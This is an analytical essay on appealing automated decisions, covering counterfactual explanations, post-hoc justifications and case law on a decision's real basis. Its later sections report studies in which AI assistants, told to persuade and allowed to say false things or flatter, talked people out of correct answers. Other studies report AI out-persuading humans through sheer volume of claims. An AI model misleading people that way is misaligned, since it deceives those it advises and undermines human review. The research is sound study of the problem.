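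These examples show that the conflicts can occur, but not how common they are in models that banks would use. The larger tree was right about only 68% of the applicants held back for testing, and approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The researchers also chose the applicant in the loan-amount example by searching all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual.

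### Whose aims count

Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own aims because most disputes never reach a court, and an institution that remains committed to its principles should accept an argument based on them. The limitation is that a student accused of cheating can argue that she did not cheat, but not that schools should allow AI in exams or that the threshold leads to too many false accusations. They acknowledge such ethical challenges but deliberately leave them aside, along with discrimination and biased data.

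Some of the worst decisions would pass this test. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses accurate predictions of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept higher interest rates. The predictions serve the lender's aim well, and one can condemn the practice without looking at the model. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly criticizes research on recourse for usually starting after someone has chosen the target, such as credit or admission.

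The restriction would be hard to defend in Nadia's case because the authority cannot choose its own aim. Even if its officials mainly wanted to save money, and stopping her supplement did that, she could still hold them to the rule on cohabitation.

The three results hold regardless of whose aim defines the target. For any target, a wrong decision about a neighbour does not show whether the decision about the applicant is wrong. But the results only concern whether the model predicts the target correctly, and a correct prediction can depend on a feature that the decision-maker has no right to use. An explanation is much more useful for showing that the model used such a feature.

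### Forbidden features, bad data and poor fit

Huang and Grote apply a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues by asking whether a counterfactual gives enough reason to review a decision, rather than to reverse it. Whether it does depends on what went wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. A system that used personality tests rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs, and a lawsuit followed. His case depends on the claim that he would have been offered an interview if he had scored better on the test. If he would have been rejected anyway, he has no clear complaint. Even if the claim is true, he still has to show that his condition lowered his score and that it has little bearing on the job. A counterfactual about race needs much less support, because race is plainly a forbidden ground for rejecting an applicant.

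It would not matter that the prediction was accurate or that race was a minor factor. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year counts as the smaller change. But if race is not among the model's inputs, there may be no such counterfactual. The model can still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode, and an applicant who wants to challenge that has to establish the connection between postcode and race herself.

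Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because a record that may be out of date shows her debt-to-income ratio as too high. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can check whether her actual ratio already meets it. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about her savings or the price of the house. Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Selbst and Barocas had already noticed that the one example of contesting a decision in Wachter and colleagues' proposal depended on inaccurate or missing data.

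A model can also be accurate overall and use correct data, but rely on a pattern that does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has given him too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he can argue that he is probably among the other 5%.

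To make this argument he has to know about iron, anaemia and his own illness, and to receive the counterfactual about his diet rather than some other one. Even then he may not have shown that the prediction is wrong. Thalassaemia often causes anaemia and fatigue, so he could well be at high risk for a reason that played no part in the model's prediction. The counterfactual helps him dispute how the model made its prediction, but it doesn't show whether he is likely to develop chronic fatigue, which is a medical question.

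### Which counterfactuals get disclosed

Even for discrimination, one counterfactual is rarely enough. Suppose a hiring system with a threshold of 0.60 gives a Black woman a score of 0.52, and that being white and being male would each add 0.05. As a white woman or a Black man, she would have scored 0.57 and still been rejected, but as a white man she would have scored 0.62 and passed. Testing race and sex separately would therefore not show that together they changed the decision.

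Ruling out discrimination completely requires testing every combination of forbidden features. If each feature has two possible values, n features produce 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Although a single counterfactual takes little computation, the complete set soon takes a great deal.

Someone therefore has to choose which explanation to give, and if the decision-maker chooses, it has an interest in leaving out whatever would help a challenger. Huang and Grote call this selectivity "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Suppose Nadia would have kept her supplement if she had used less electricity, but also if she had been born in a different country. The authority could tell her only about the electricity. Everything it told her would be true, but she would not learn that her country of birth also affected the decision,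 which is her best ground for a challenge.

Selbst and Barocas noted in 2018 that American credit law gives no formal guidance on measuring which reasons matter most, so it would not have prevented such a choice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this still leaves too much out, since race need not be the main reason for a rejection to be a ground for contesting it.

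### Letting the decision subject ask

Huang and Grote propose that the decision subject should choose the counterfactuals herself. She would ask the model a limited number of questions about what the result would have been if certain facts about her had been different. Behm could ask about his test score and then about his race. The institution could no longer steer him towards the answer it preferred, and he could draw on things that only he knows, such as past job reports showing that his condition had not affected his work.

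The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People therefore have to choose their questions carefully. They could start with their strongest suspicions or cover different kinds of feature. With ten questions, a person could test fewer than a third of the possible combinations of five forbidden features.

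Before Huang and Grote made their proposal, Selbst and Barocas had warned that interactive tools of this general kind might "do more to placate than elucidate". They reasoned that people who see a few results tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits them and to assume that each feature has a separate effect. The rejected woman in the hiring example might ask about race, then about sex, get the same answer both times, and wrongly conclude that neither had mattered.

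She might also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life well but not which parts of it are relevant. They suggest giving people summaries of the features a model relies on most and, if that isn't enough, a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. A good case worker would know to ask about race and sex together.

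Case workers are expensive, and there are other drawbacks. People who understand a model can game it, and this is easier for those who are already well off. Companies may have to reveal business secrets, and institutions might face stricter demands for transparency than they do when people make the decisions. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is worth accepting.

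## Whether an appeal should look past the justification to the real basis of the decision

If the way a model reached its result could never make a decision wrong, nobody would need to question the model or pay a case worker to help. Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu defended a view close to this in 2026. They argue that a person who wants to challenge a decision needs its justification and gains nothing from an account of the computation. Savulescu also co-wrote the paper by Babic and colleagues, which reaches a similar conclusion through a comparison with appeal courts.

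Their opponents think a reviewer must sometimes find out the real basis of a decision, meaning whatever actually produced it, including the motivating reasons of any official who decided with a model's help.

### The argument and the chemotherapy case

Muralidharan and Savulescu do not number their premises, but the argument has four steps:

1. A challenge is warranted only if the decision fails to meet the norms that apply to it.
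2. Whether it meets them depends on the facts, the evidence available to the decision-maker and the merits of the other options.
3. How the system computed its output changes none of these, except in unusual circumstances.
4. Knowing how the system computed its output is therefore irrelevant to a challenge.

On this view, a model can at best identify the right option, and that option is no worse if the model reaches it in an odd way. Muralidharan and Savulescu add that the way is usually odd, because models rely on proxies for what matters. They mention a health-care programme, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used patients' expected medical spending to decide who got extra resources. The researchers could see how the programme calculated spending, but that did not tell them whether it chose the right patients. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected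 spending, so the programme underestimated Black patients' needs. Whether that made its choices wrong depends on whether the resources should go to those who need them most or those who would benefit most.

The main example is a patient called Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. Palliative care therefore suits him better, though he does not see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The software she consults recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity.

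Dave would learn from an explanation that his ethnicity counted. Muralidharan and Savulescu think this would give him no ground for a challenge, since palliative care is still the best option for him and he would be mistaken to choose chemotherapy in protest. The explanation would not help Susan much either, because she has overlooked how much food matters to Dave and overlooks it again when she rechecks her reasoning. A justification would show her what she missed.

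One proposal is to have a second model write the justification for the first model's recommendation. The second model's argument might have nothing to do with how the first model arrived at that recommendation.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks Dave should know about the role of his ethnicity. If the information leaves his priorities unchanged, it is irrelevant to whether palliative care suits him. If it changes them, he is being irrational, just as he would be if he changed them because of a coin toss. They conclude that there is no good reason to tell him.

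This leaves out a third possibility, that the information helps Dave judge whether the recommendation fits his existing priorities. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with his background care about food as much as he does, and the software recommends palliative care to all 100. The other 20 may be getting bad advice. If one of them learns that the software used his ethnicity, he can ask what it was a proxy for, and may discover that the recommendation assumed something false about him. Muralidharan and Savulescu stipulate that palliative care is best for Dave, but Dave and Susan don't know that when they read the recommendation.

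They could reply that a justification would serve those 20 patients better. "Palliative care suits you because food matters so much to you" states the assumption, so a patient can see at once that it is false. This is a good reply if the justification does state the assumption.

Dave's case is also unlike an appeal because the choice is his. He can turn down palliative care without proving that anyone made a mistake, and the main standard is his own values. Someone refused a loan has to persuade another person, under rules that exist partly to protect her from the institution.

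### The computation as evidence

The fourth step does not follow from the third. Even if the computation cannot make a decision right or wrong, it may be evidence of whether the decision is right.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor in much the same position as Susan. She prefers one treatment, the model recommends another, and she learns that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation. She looks into this, finds that the ethnicity is associated with genetic dispositions to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. Savulescu is an author of both papers, but in this one the explanation helps, because the doctor, unlike Susan, can work out what ethnicity was a proxy for.

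Lim and colleagues treat this benefit as one consideration in favour of transparent models, to be weighed against others such as accuracy, and they limit their claim to medicine. They accept that justifications could in principle provide the same benefit, but they compare a model that defends every output to a rhetorician whom a doctor has hired to defend all her decisions.

The case for examining the computation on appeal is stronger when the justification relies on the model's output. For example, the benefits authority might write to Nadia that she probably lives with a partner because her score is 0.71 and she uses a lot of electricity. Her electricity use is already part of the score, so the authority would be counting it twice. A reviewer could not notice this without knowing what went into the score. Muralidharan and Savulescu say that correctness depends partly on the available evidence,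 and if a score is part of the evidence, a reviewer needs to know how strongly it supports the conclusion. If the authority relied only on a tenancy agreement and a neighbour's statement, the reviewer could ignore the score.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who decides with a model's help needs to know the model's own reasons. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert thinks that April is one of the three best applicants for a job. She has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The hiring software ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against women of colour. Herbert knows that an independent body has certified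 the software as reliable and that such software can have hidden biases. He can't tell whether April's ranking reflects her likelihood of leaving or a bias, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the software or his own judgment.

An explanation would let Herbert compare his reasons with the basis of the software's recommendation. The two might differ on a fact, such as how much experience April has, or on what the facts show. If the software relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and become suspicious. Baum and colleagues conclude that if he follows a biased recommendation without an explanation, he is not directly responsible for discriminating against April, because he was in no position to know that he was doing so. Their concern is the moral responsibility of the person who decides, but a reviewer with only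 April's file and ranking would be no better placed than Herbert to recognise the discrimination.

Muralidharan and Savulescu would give Herbert a justification instead. If April is likely to leave within a year, he can weigh that fact whether or not the software used it. This works well if the software was right about her. If the software was biased, the second model might still produce the argument that she will leave early, and that might be true. But the model would have produced objections to April only because the software had already marked her down. A white man who was just as likely to leave would have stayed on the list, and nobody would have looked for reasons to remove him.

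*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that a doctor who relies on an opaque system does not know that the beliefs he forms from it are true, and that they could easily be false even if he has evidence that the system is reliable. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that explanations would not supply this knowledge because explanations reveal only proxies. Whoever is right, most appeals do not depend on whether the decision-maker knew anything in this strict sense. In Nadia's case, the authority has to show that cohabitation is more likely than not, which it can do without knowing that she has a partner.

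Babic and colleagues raise a further difficulty for Baum and colleagues by doubting that machines have discernible motives. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that an explanation in terms of reasons presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack, and recommends treating the output of explanation software as causal. Baum and colleagues use a looser notion, on which any information that plays the right part in producing a recommendation counts as one of the system's reasons. A reviewer usually doesn't need to settle this dispute. To find out whether April's race lowered her ranking, he needs to know what caused the ranking, and he doesn't need to know whether the software had anything like a motive.

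### Norms that concern the basis itself

The most serious objection is to the second step. Some norms forbid deciding for a particular reason. If a bank may not refuse anyone a loan because of race, then facts about an applicant's finances cannot settle whether the bank complied when it refused him. Babic and colleagues accept that such norms may exist, and suggest that a society may want to keep race, ethnicity and religion out of decisions about kidneys whatever the consequences.

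Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the case of Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680 who applies for a loan. The bank's model refuses him, and a second model justifies the refusal on the grounds that his score is below 720 and his income is within a certain bracket. The bank's model does not refuse similar white applicants if they score at least 660. Both cut-offs are reasonable, because banks may differ in how much risk they accept. The banker who reads Sam's justification does not remember the ones she read for other applicants, so she sees nothing wrong.

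Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that Sam has a complaint, even though the bank's refusal satisfies a reasonable standard. He would have none if a decision only had to be defensible on the facts and the evidence. They think the problem is in the bank's justifications, which cannot all be right if it holds some people to 720 and similar people to 660. Regular audits comparing the justifications would expose this double standard without auditors having to look inside the model.

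Such an audit would catch this bank, because the auditor would only have to find a white applicant with a score of 680 and the same income who got the loan. But Sam cannot carry out the audit himself, since he has only his own letter. The audit also works only if the justifications are simple, because any two applicants differ in something that a justification could cite. If the white applicant had been in his job for four years and Sam for two, the second model could write that a score under 720 is too low for someone with less than three years in a job. The two letters would then be consistent. The auditor would have to check whether the bank applied the three-year condition to everyone, or ignore the letters and compare refusal rates for Black and white applicants with similar finances.

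In each of these checks, the auditor looks for evidence of the real basis. Inconsistent letters matter because they suggest that race made the difference. If two branches had used different cut-offs by mistake, the letters would also be inconsistent, but Sam's being Black would not have been the reason he lost the loan. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue persuasively that audits may well be a better way to discover discrimination than reading the model, but that does not make the basis irrelevant to Sam's challenge.

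Consistency could also leave Sam's application refused, because the bank could achieve it by refusing white applicants below 720 as well.

Muralidharan and Savulescu have another reason to doubt that looking inside the model would help. Past and present injustice affects how likely people are to repay, partly through things a bank cannot measure separately, such as investment habits. An accurate model will therefore almost inevitably use race, or a substitute such as a name or an address. They think such a model can still be procedurally fair, because it assesses everyone by how likely they are to repay, although they accept that the resulting loans may be unfair in substance. They compare using such a model to charging women less for car insurance if the evidence shows that women drive more safely.

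Lawmakers and courts have often rejected this reasoning. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and a lender that openly counts race against applicants cannot defend itself by showing that race predicts default. Even if these laws are mistaken, a reviewer who applies them must find out whether sex or race played a part in the decision.

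### A fair banker and a biased model

Muralidharan and Savulescu also argue that a procedure can be fair even if its algorithm uses unfair criteria, because fairness depends on how the human decides. In their example, a banker who works without software refuses Shyam, an Indian man with a score of 680, because the bank requires 700. Her records show that the bank applies this cut-off to everyone in a similar position. In a second version, she uses a model that always reports the same cut-off but actually uses 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. The banker makes the same decisions by the same standard as before, so Muralidharan and Savulescu think it would be arbitrary to call her procedure unfair.

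The verdict is credible in Shyam's case. With a score of 680 he would have failed either test, so his ethnicity made no difference to him. But that is itself a fact about the real basis of his refusal. For an Indian applicant with a score of 705, ethnicity would decide the outcome.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also discuss that applicant, and they expect the banker to grant him the loan. If the justification gives his true score, she can see that it is above 700, and if the second model generates a false, lower score, it will not match his file. In either case, she can overrule the software.

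The example therefore needs a banker who reads each justification, checks it against the file and is willing to disagree. A colleague might instead accept every recommendation and file the justifications unread. The stated cut-off of 700 would then play no part in her decisions, and the applicant with 705 would be refused a loan because he is Indian. Until he applies, the two bankers' records would be identical. To show that its procedure is fair, the bank has to show that its staff decide for the stated reasons, which is a claim about their motivating reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu can disregard the basis of the model's recommendation only by relying on the basis of the banker's decision.

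This defence is not available if no human makes the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu define algorithmic decision-making as a process in which a human can accept or reject the algorithm's recommendation, so their argument does not apply to the benefits authority, which stops the supplement on the score alone. If the model is biased, so is the authority's procedure, and a justification that the authority sends Nadia afterwards does not describe anyone's reasons for stopping her supplement.

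Part of the argument still holds for Nadia. Whether she lives with a partner does not depend on how the model calculated her score, and an auditor can still compare the authority's justifications with one another. A human reviewer could also decide her case on proper grounds, but the model's decision would still stand for claimants who don't appeal.

### Trial judges, officials and their reasons

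Muralidharan and Savulescu believe they are holding software to the standard that people already have to meet. They write that we check whether human decisions were procedurally fair by asking whether the stated reasons were reasonable and consistently applied, and whether the decisions fit them. We do not usually try to find out what the decision-maker was actually thinking.

Babic and colleagues find the same practice in American federal appeals. An appeal court generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. It examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not ask what else may have influenced her, even if its members suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. In another of their examples, a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands, and her interpretation is as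 persuasive as the reasons she gives for it, whether or not she wants to protect wetlands. They add that judges may not know their own motives.

American courts extend this restraint to officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision on rates.

The comparison between a trial judge and software is weaker than it looks, because the judge writes her own opinion and publishes it before anyone appeals. A second model that composes an argument for another model's output is more like a lawyer who defends a judgment on appeal. Babic and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that an appeal court reviews an existing justification, whereas the subject of an automated decision may be asking for the first one.

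Courts also have practical reasons for not examining how a judge actually reached a decision. They cannot have the judge decide the same case afresh with a defendant of a different race, but an institution can rerun a model with an altered record in seconds. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American administrative law came to rely on records and stated reasons because courts could not reproduce the expertise of the agencies they supervised. He suggests, more speculatively, that progress in interpretability could one day permit checks that are impossible with human officials. If courts decline to examine a judge's real reasons partly because they cannot observe them, their practice is weak evidence that those reasons would not matter.

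### When courts look at the real grounds

Outside ordinary appeals, courts often refuse to accept a good argument that was not the decision-maker's own. The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would not let them convert it on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on rules that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the decision. The Commission's lawyers then defended it by citing the Commission's experience with reorganisations. The Court held that it must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result for the new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

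*Chenery* limits the agency to the grounds it recorded, so it cannot defend its decision with a justification composed for the appeal, even a sound one. Applying this rule does not require anyone to investigate motives. Under a similar rule, the benefits authority could not defend its original decision with a tenancy agreement that an official found months later. To rely on the agreement, it would have to make a new decision, and Nadia could respond to the agreement first.

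*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) goes further. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the evidence before him could support his choice. On a simple version of the appeal-court analogy, that would have been enough to uphold the decision. But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his department had prompted the Justice Department to request it. By five votes to four, the Court treated the stated reason as contrived and sent the matter back. The majority said that a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones, but in this case the voting-rights reason did not account for the decision at all.

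English courts are wary of reasons given after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family asked the council for housing and said they had left Greece because of harassment. The council refused, stating in its letter that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. When the family went to court, an official instead argued that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if they had been harassed. The Court of Appeal set the decision aside. It said that late evidence may clarify a decision-maker's reasons, and may exceptionally correct or add to them, but should not normally replace them. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court set out what to ask about late reasons, including whether they were the original ones and whether someone might have composed them afterwards to support the decision.

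By that test, a court would have good cause to reject the output of Muralidharan and Savulescu's second model if the institution offered it as the reason for its decision, because the model is designed to generate its argument after the decision. The institution could still offer the argument openly as a new case for the same result, if the reviewer has the power to consider one.

In discrimination law, the basis of a decision is part of what makes it unlawful. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier statute, a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The council meant well, but the House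 of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have got in free if he had been a woman. Since the test does not require hostility, a reviewer can apply it to a model, which has no intentions, by asking whether the decision would have been different if the person had been of the other sex.

English courts have also dealt with people who innocently act on someone else's false or biased information, like the banker in the lending example who relies on a biased model. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager wanted to get rid of an employee who had reported suspected misconduct, so he made it appear that she was bad at her job. A second manager believed this and dismissed her in good faith. The Supreme Court looked past the invented reason and held that the real reason for the dismissal was her report. By contrast, in *Reynolds v CLFIS* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager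 who innocently relies on biased information does not himself discriminate, although whoever supplied it may have done. Neither case involved software, but both courts were willing to trace the decision to its source. Even if the banker is blameless, Sam can still complain about the bank's use of the model.

Babic and colleagues make one exception to their analogy in a footnote. Evidence that a trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant on appeal. They call this an extreme case, but the principle behind it is common. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. The judges did not believe that the shares had influenced him, and they then decided in the company's favour themselves.

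### Which challenges need the real basis

Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument succeeds when a challenge is about whether a decision is correct under a rule that doesn't govern how the decision-maker should reach it. It fails when the challenge relies on a norm about the basis of the decision, and it needs a qualification if the model's output serves as evidence. The table applies this to complaints Nadia might make.

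| Nadia's complaint | What the reviewer needs to know about the real basis |
|---|---|
| I do not live with a partner. | Nothing, if the reviewer can decide the facts afresh. |
| You have misread the rule on cohabitation. | Nothing beyond the reading on which the authority relies. |
| The score of 0.71 is poor evidence about my household. | What went into the score and how reliable it is, as far as the authority relies on it. |
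| You have changed your reasons since you stopped the supplement. | The grounds on record at the time, but not anyone's private motives. |
| You stopped it because I was born abroad. | Whether her country of birth affected the result. |
| The official who confirmed it had taken a bribe. | Whether he had, however good his stated reasons are. |

The answer also depends on the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who can only check whether the authority acted lawfully has to examine the grounds on which it acted. If the reviewer can instead decide the case afresh, the new decision has its own basis, and a defect in the original decision may no longer affect whether Nadia gets the money.

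The real basis of the decision may still affect whether the authority wronged Nadia. Suppose she does live with a partner, but the model gave her a high score only because she was born abroad, and the authority continues to pay claimants born in the country who also live with partners. A reviewer who decided only whether she qualifies for the supplement of 420 euros a month would rightly dismiss her appeal. But she could have a good claim for discrimination, and she could not prove it without evidence of why the authority picked her out.

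## Whether a reviewer can tell a sound justification from a persuasive one

A reviewer could settle several of Nadia's possible complaints by examining the authority's justification, without asking how the model worked. That protects her only if he notices when the justification is bad. Muralidharan and Savulescu think a well-informed reader often will. They argue that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a mistake, such as a false claim, the omission of a fact that would defeat the argument, or a conclusion that does not follow. A user who knows the subject can find the mistake and reject the decision. They also cite research in which language models invented more when asked to defend falsehoods, which would mean that most of the mistakes occur in justifications of wrong decisions.

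This combines a claim about logic with a claim about people, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

### What logic guarantees

If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, its conclusion is true. So if the authority is not permitted to stop Nadia's supplement, any argument that it is permitted to do so must have a false premise or a faulty inference.

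But the authority's argument is about probability. If Nadia's score of 0.71 is accurate, the authority knows nothing else about her, and the law accepts such figures as proof, then the argument for stopping her supplement contains no mistake, even if she lives alone. Muralidharan and Savulescu can reply that the decision was correct on the available evidence. That defends the logical claim, but Nadia still loses money she should have kept, and no reader could have learned why from the justification. The file doesn't record that she lives alone, so somebody has to ask her.

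A flawed justification also does not prove that the decision is wrong, because an official may defend a correct refusal badly, for example by citing the wrong section of the act. It is evidence of a wrong decision, but weak evidence if correct decisions often come with flawed justifications too.

Muralidharan and Savulescu concede that readers may be poor at spotting bad arguments and that a plausible bad argument could do harm. They answer that institutions can also make their systems more reliable, so that fewer bad justifications arise. They add that people are even worse at writing a sound justification from scratch than at finding errors in someone else's, which is why journals use peer review. That is probably true, but a reviewer who ignores the authority's defence can read the file without having to write a defence himself. In some of the experiments below, people judged better before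 they heard the argument than afterwards.

### When reasons should outweigh a track record

Muralidharan and Savulescu test their view on two imaginary systems. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons. System B is right 80% of the time, and a second model writes a justification for each of its outputs. They argue that when the two disagree, which one to follow depends on what B's justification contains, even though A is more accurate. A is still sometimes wrong, and if the justification points to a fact showing that this is such a case, A's record is no longer a strong reason to follow it.

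A reviewer can be justified in siding with the less accurate of two systems because of the reasons it gives, but those reasons have to be very good. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and system B 80%, each question has only two possible answers, and the systems make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 206 times, with A right in 198 of those cases and B in 8. Suppose also that the reviewer finds B's reasons convincing in all 8 cases where B is right. If he also finds them convincing in more than 8 of the 198 cases where B is wrong, or about 4%, he will usually be wrong when he is convinced. He should therefore side with B only if its reasons are of a kind that almost never supports a wrong answer.

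A reviewer can check some reasons directly. Suppose that, for the lender with the 45% debt-to-income limit, A classifies an applicant as over the limit and B classifies her as under it. B's justification refers to a new payslip that puts her ratio at 40%. The reviewer can ask her employer whether the payslip is genuine and calculate the ratio himself. If both check out, A's 99% is irrelevant. But a page of fluent argument about what Nadia's electricity use suggests could accompany either result, so its fluency gives the reviewer no reason to abandon A.

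### Reasons make decisions seem fairer

People like to be given reasons, whether a human or an automated system makes the decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented official decisions: an asylum seeker's transfer to another reception centre, a place in a bilingual daycare centre and admission to a master's programme. Each participant saw decisions made by either a human or an automated system, with one of five kinds of reasoning, and rated their fairness on seven-point scales.

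Automated decisions seemed less fair than human ones overall. A letter that stated the criteria and applied them to the person raised the fairness rating by about 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 for automated ones, compared with a letter that gave no reasons. This narrowed the gap between the two from about 0.5 points to about 0.2.

Some letters gave only an empty reason, that the decision was based on "the applicable regulations", which any authority could write about any decision. Even this reason raised the rating by 0.4 points for humans and 0.3 for machines.

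The experiment did not measure whether reasons help people recognise a correct decision. The participants had no file to check, and Henning and Langenbach did not compare correct decisions with incorrect ones. A mother who reads that her chosen daycare centres are full cannot tell from the letter whether they are. Perceived fairness matters to a public authority because people are more willing to comply with procedures they consider fair. But if a good letter makes wrong refusals seem fair too, fewer people will appeal against them.

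### Reasons for wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 420 American students answered 30 puzzles, mostly about physics and probability, and then received advice from an AI system on five of them. The fifth piece of advice was always wrong, and it was about a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Of the students who only saw a message naming the supposedly correct answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question with the system for up to five minutes.

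In the conversation, the system could answer objections and flatter people as well as give reasons. It was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to say false things. A model that justifies official decisions presumably would not be allowed to say false things, but it would also have to defend an answer that somebody else had chosen.

Experience with the system protected the students only if they found out the right answers. Among those who discussed the questions and got feedback after each one, 21% followed the final wrong advice if the system had been wrong all four times before, and 67% did if it had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. A reviewer of benefit decisions is closer to the students without feedback, because he rarely finds out later who was living in a household. Even with feedback, the 67%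 who followed the wrong advice had learned to trust the system rather than to recognise a bad argument.

Two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues give some support to Muralidharan and Savulescu's condition that the reader must know the subject. The first question students discussed with the system was one they had felt sure about. When the system contradicted them on it, 84% accepted its answer if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students had been least sure, whether the system was arguing for the truth made no significant difference.

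Better evidence for their view comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from an AI system that was right on six. People who saw only the system's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. People who also saw explanations written by the system corrected 47.5%, and they accepted its correct answers more often too. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with the system's 60%.

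This did not carry over to visual puzzles. People who saw a written explanation with those puzzles corrected only 16% of the mistakes and were no more accurate overall than people who saw just the answer. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident in their solutions to such puzzles but no more accurate.

The difference between the tasks makes sense because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. In an appeal, a reviewer can check this way whether a conclusion follows from the wording of a rule, but not whether Nadia lives with a partner. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

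Even at the LSAT rates, System B would still be less accurate than System A. Readers who saw the explanations accepted 89.2% of correct answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, reviewers of a system that was right 80% of the time would be right in about 81% of cases, because they would overturn almost as many correct decisions as they fixed wrong ones. To reach 99%, they would have to fix 19 of every 20 mistakes without overturning any correct decisions.

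### The number of claims

A justification may persuade just because it is long. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, mostly about British political issues, with 6,923 people. AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than champion debaters did.

The systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to a human debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

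These people were chatting about policy and had no duty to check anything, so a conscientious reviewer would surely do better. But a reviewer has limited time, and 37 claims take longer to check than 12. There is a good case for requiring the authority to name the few facts its decision depends on, and for ignoring the rest.

### Hearing the other side

In an appeal, someone is supposed to argue the other side. Researchers who study how people might supervise very capable AI systems have tested whether hearing opposing arguments helps people judge correctly. In a debate, two AI advisers defend opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. For comparison, other judges hear only one adviser, who is right about half the time.

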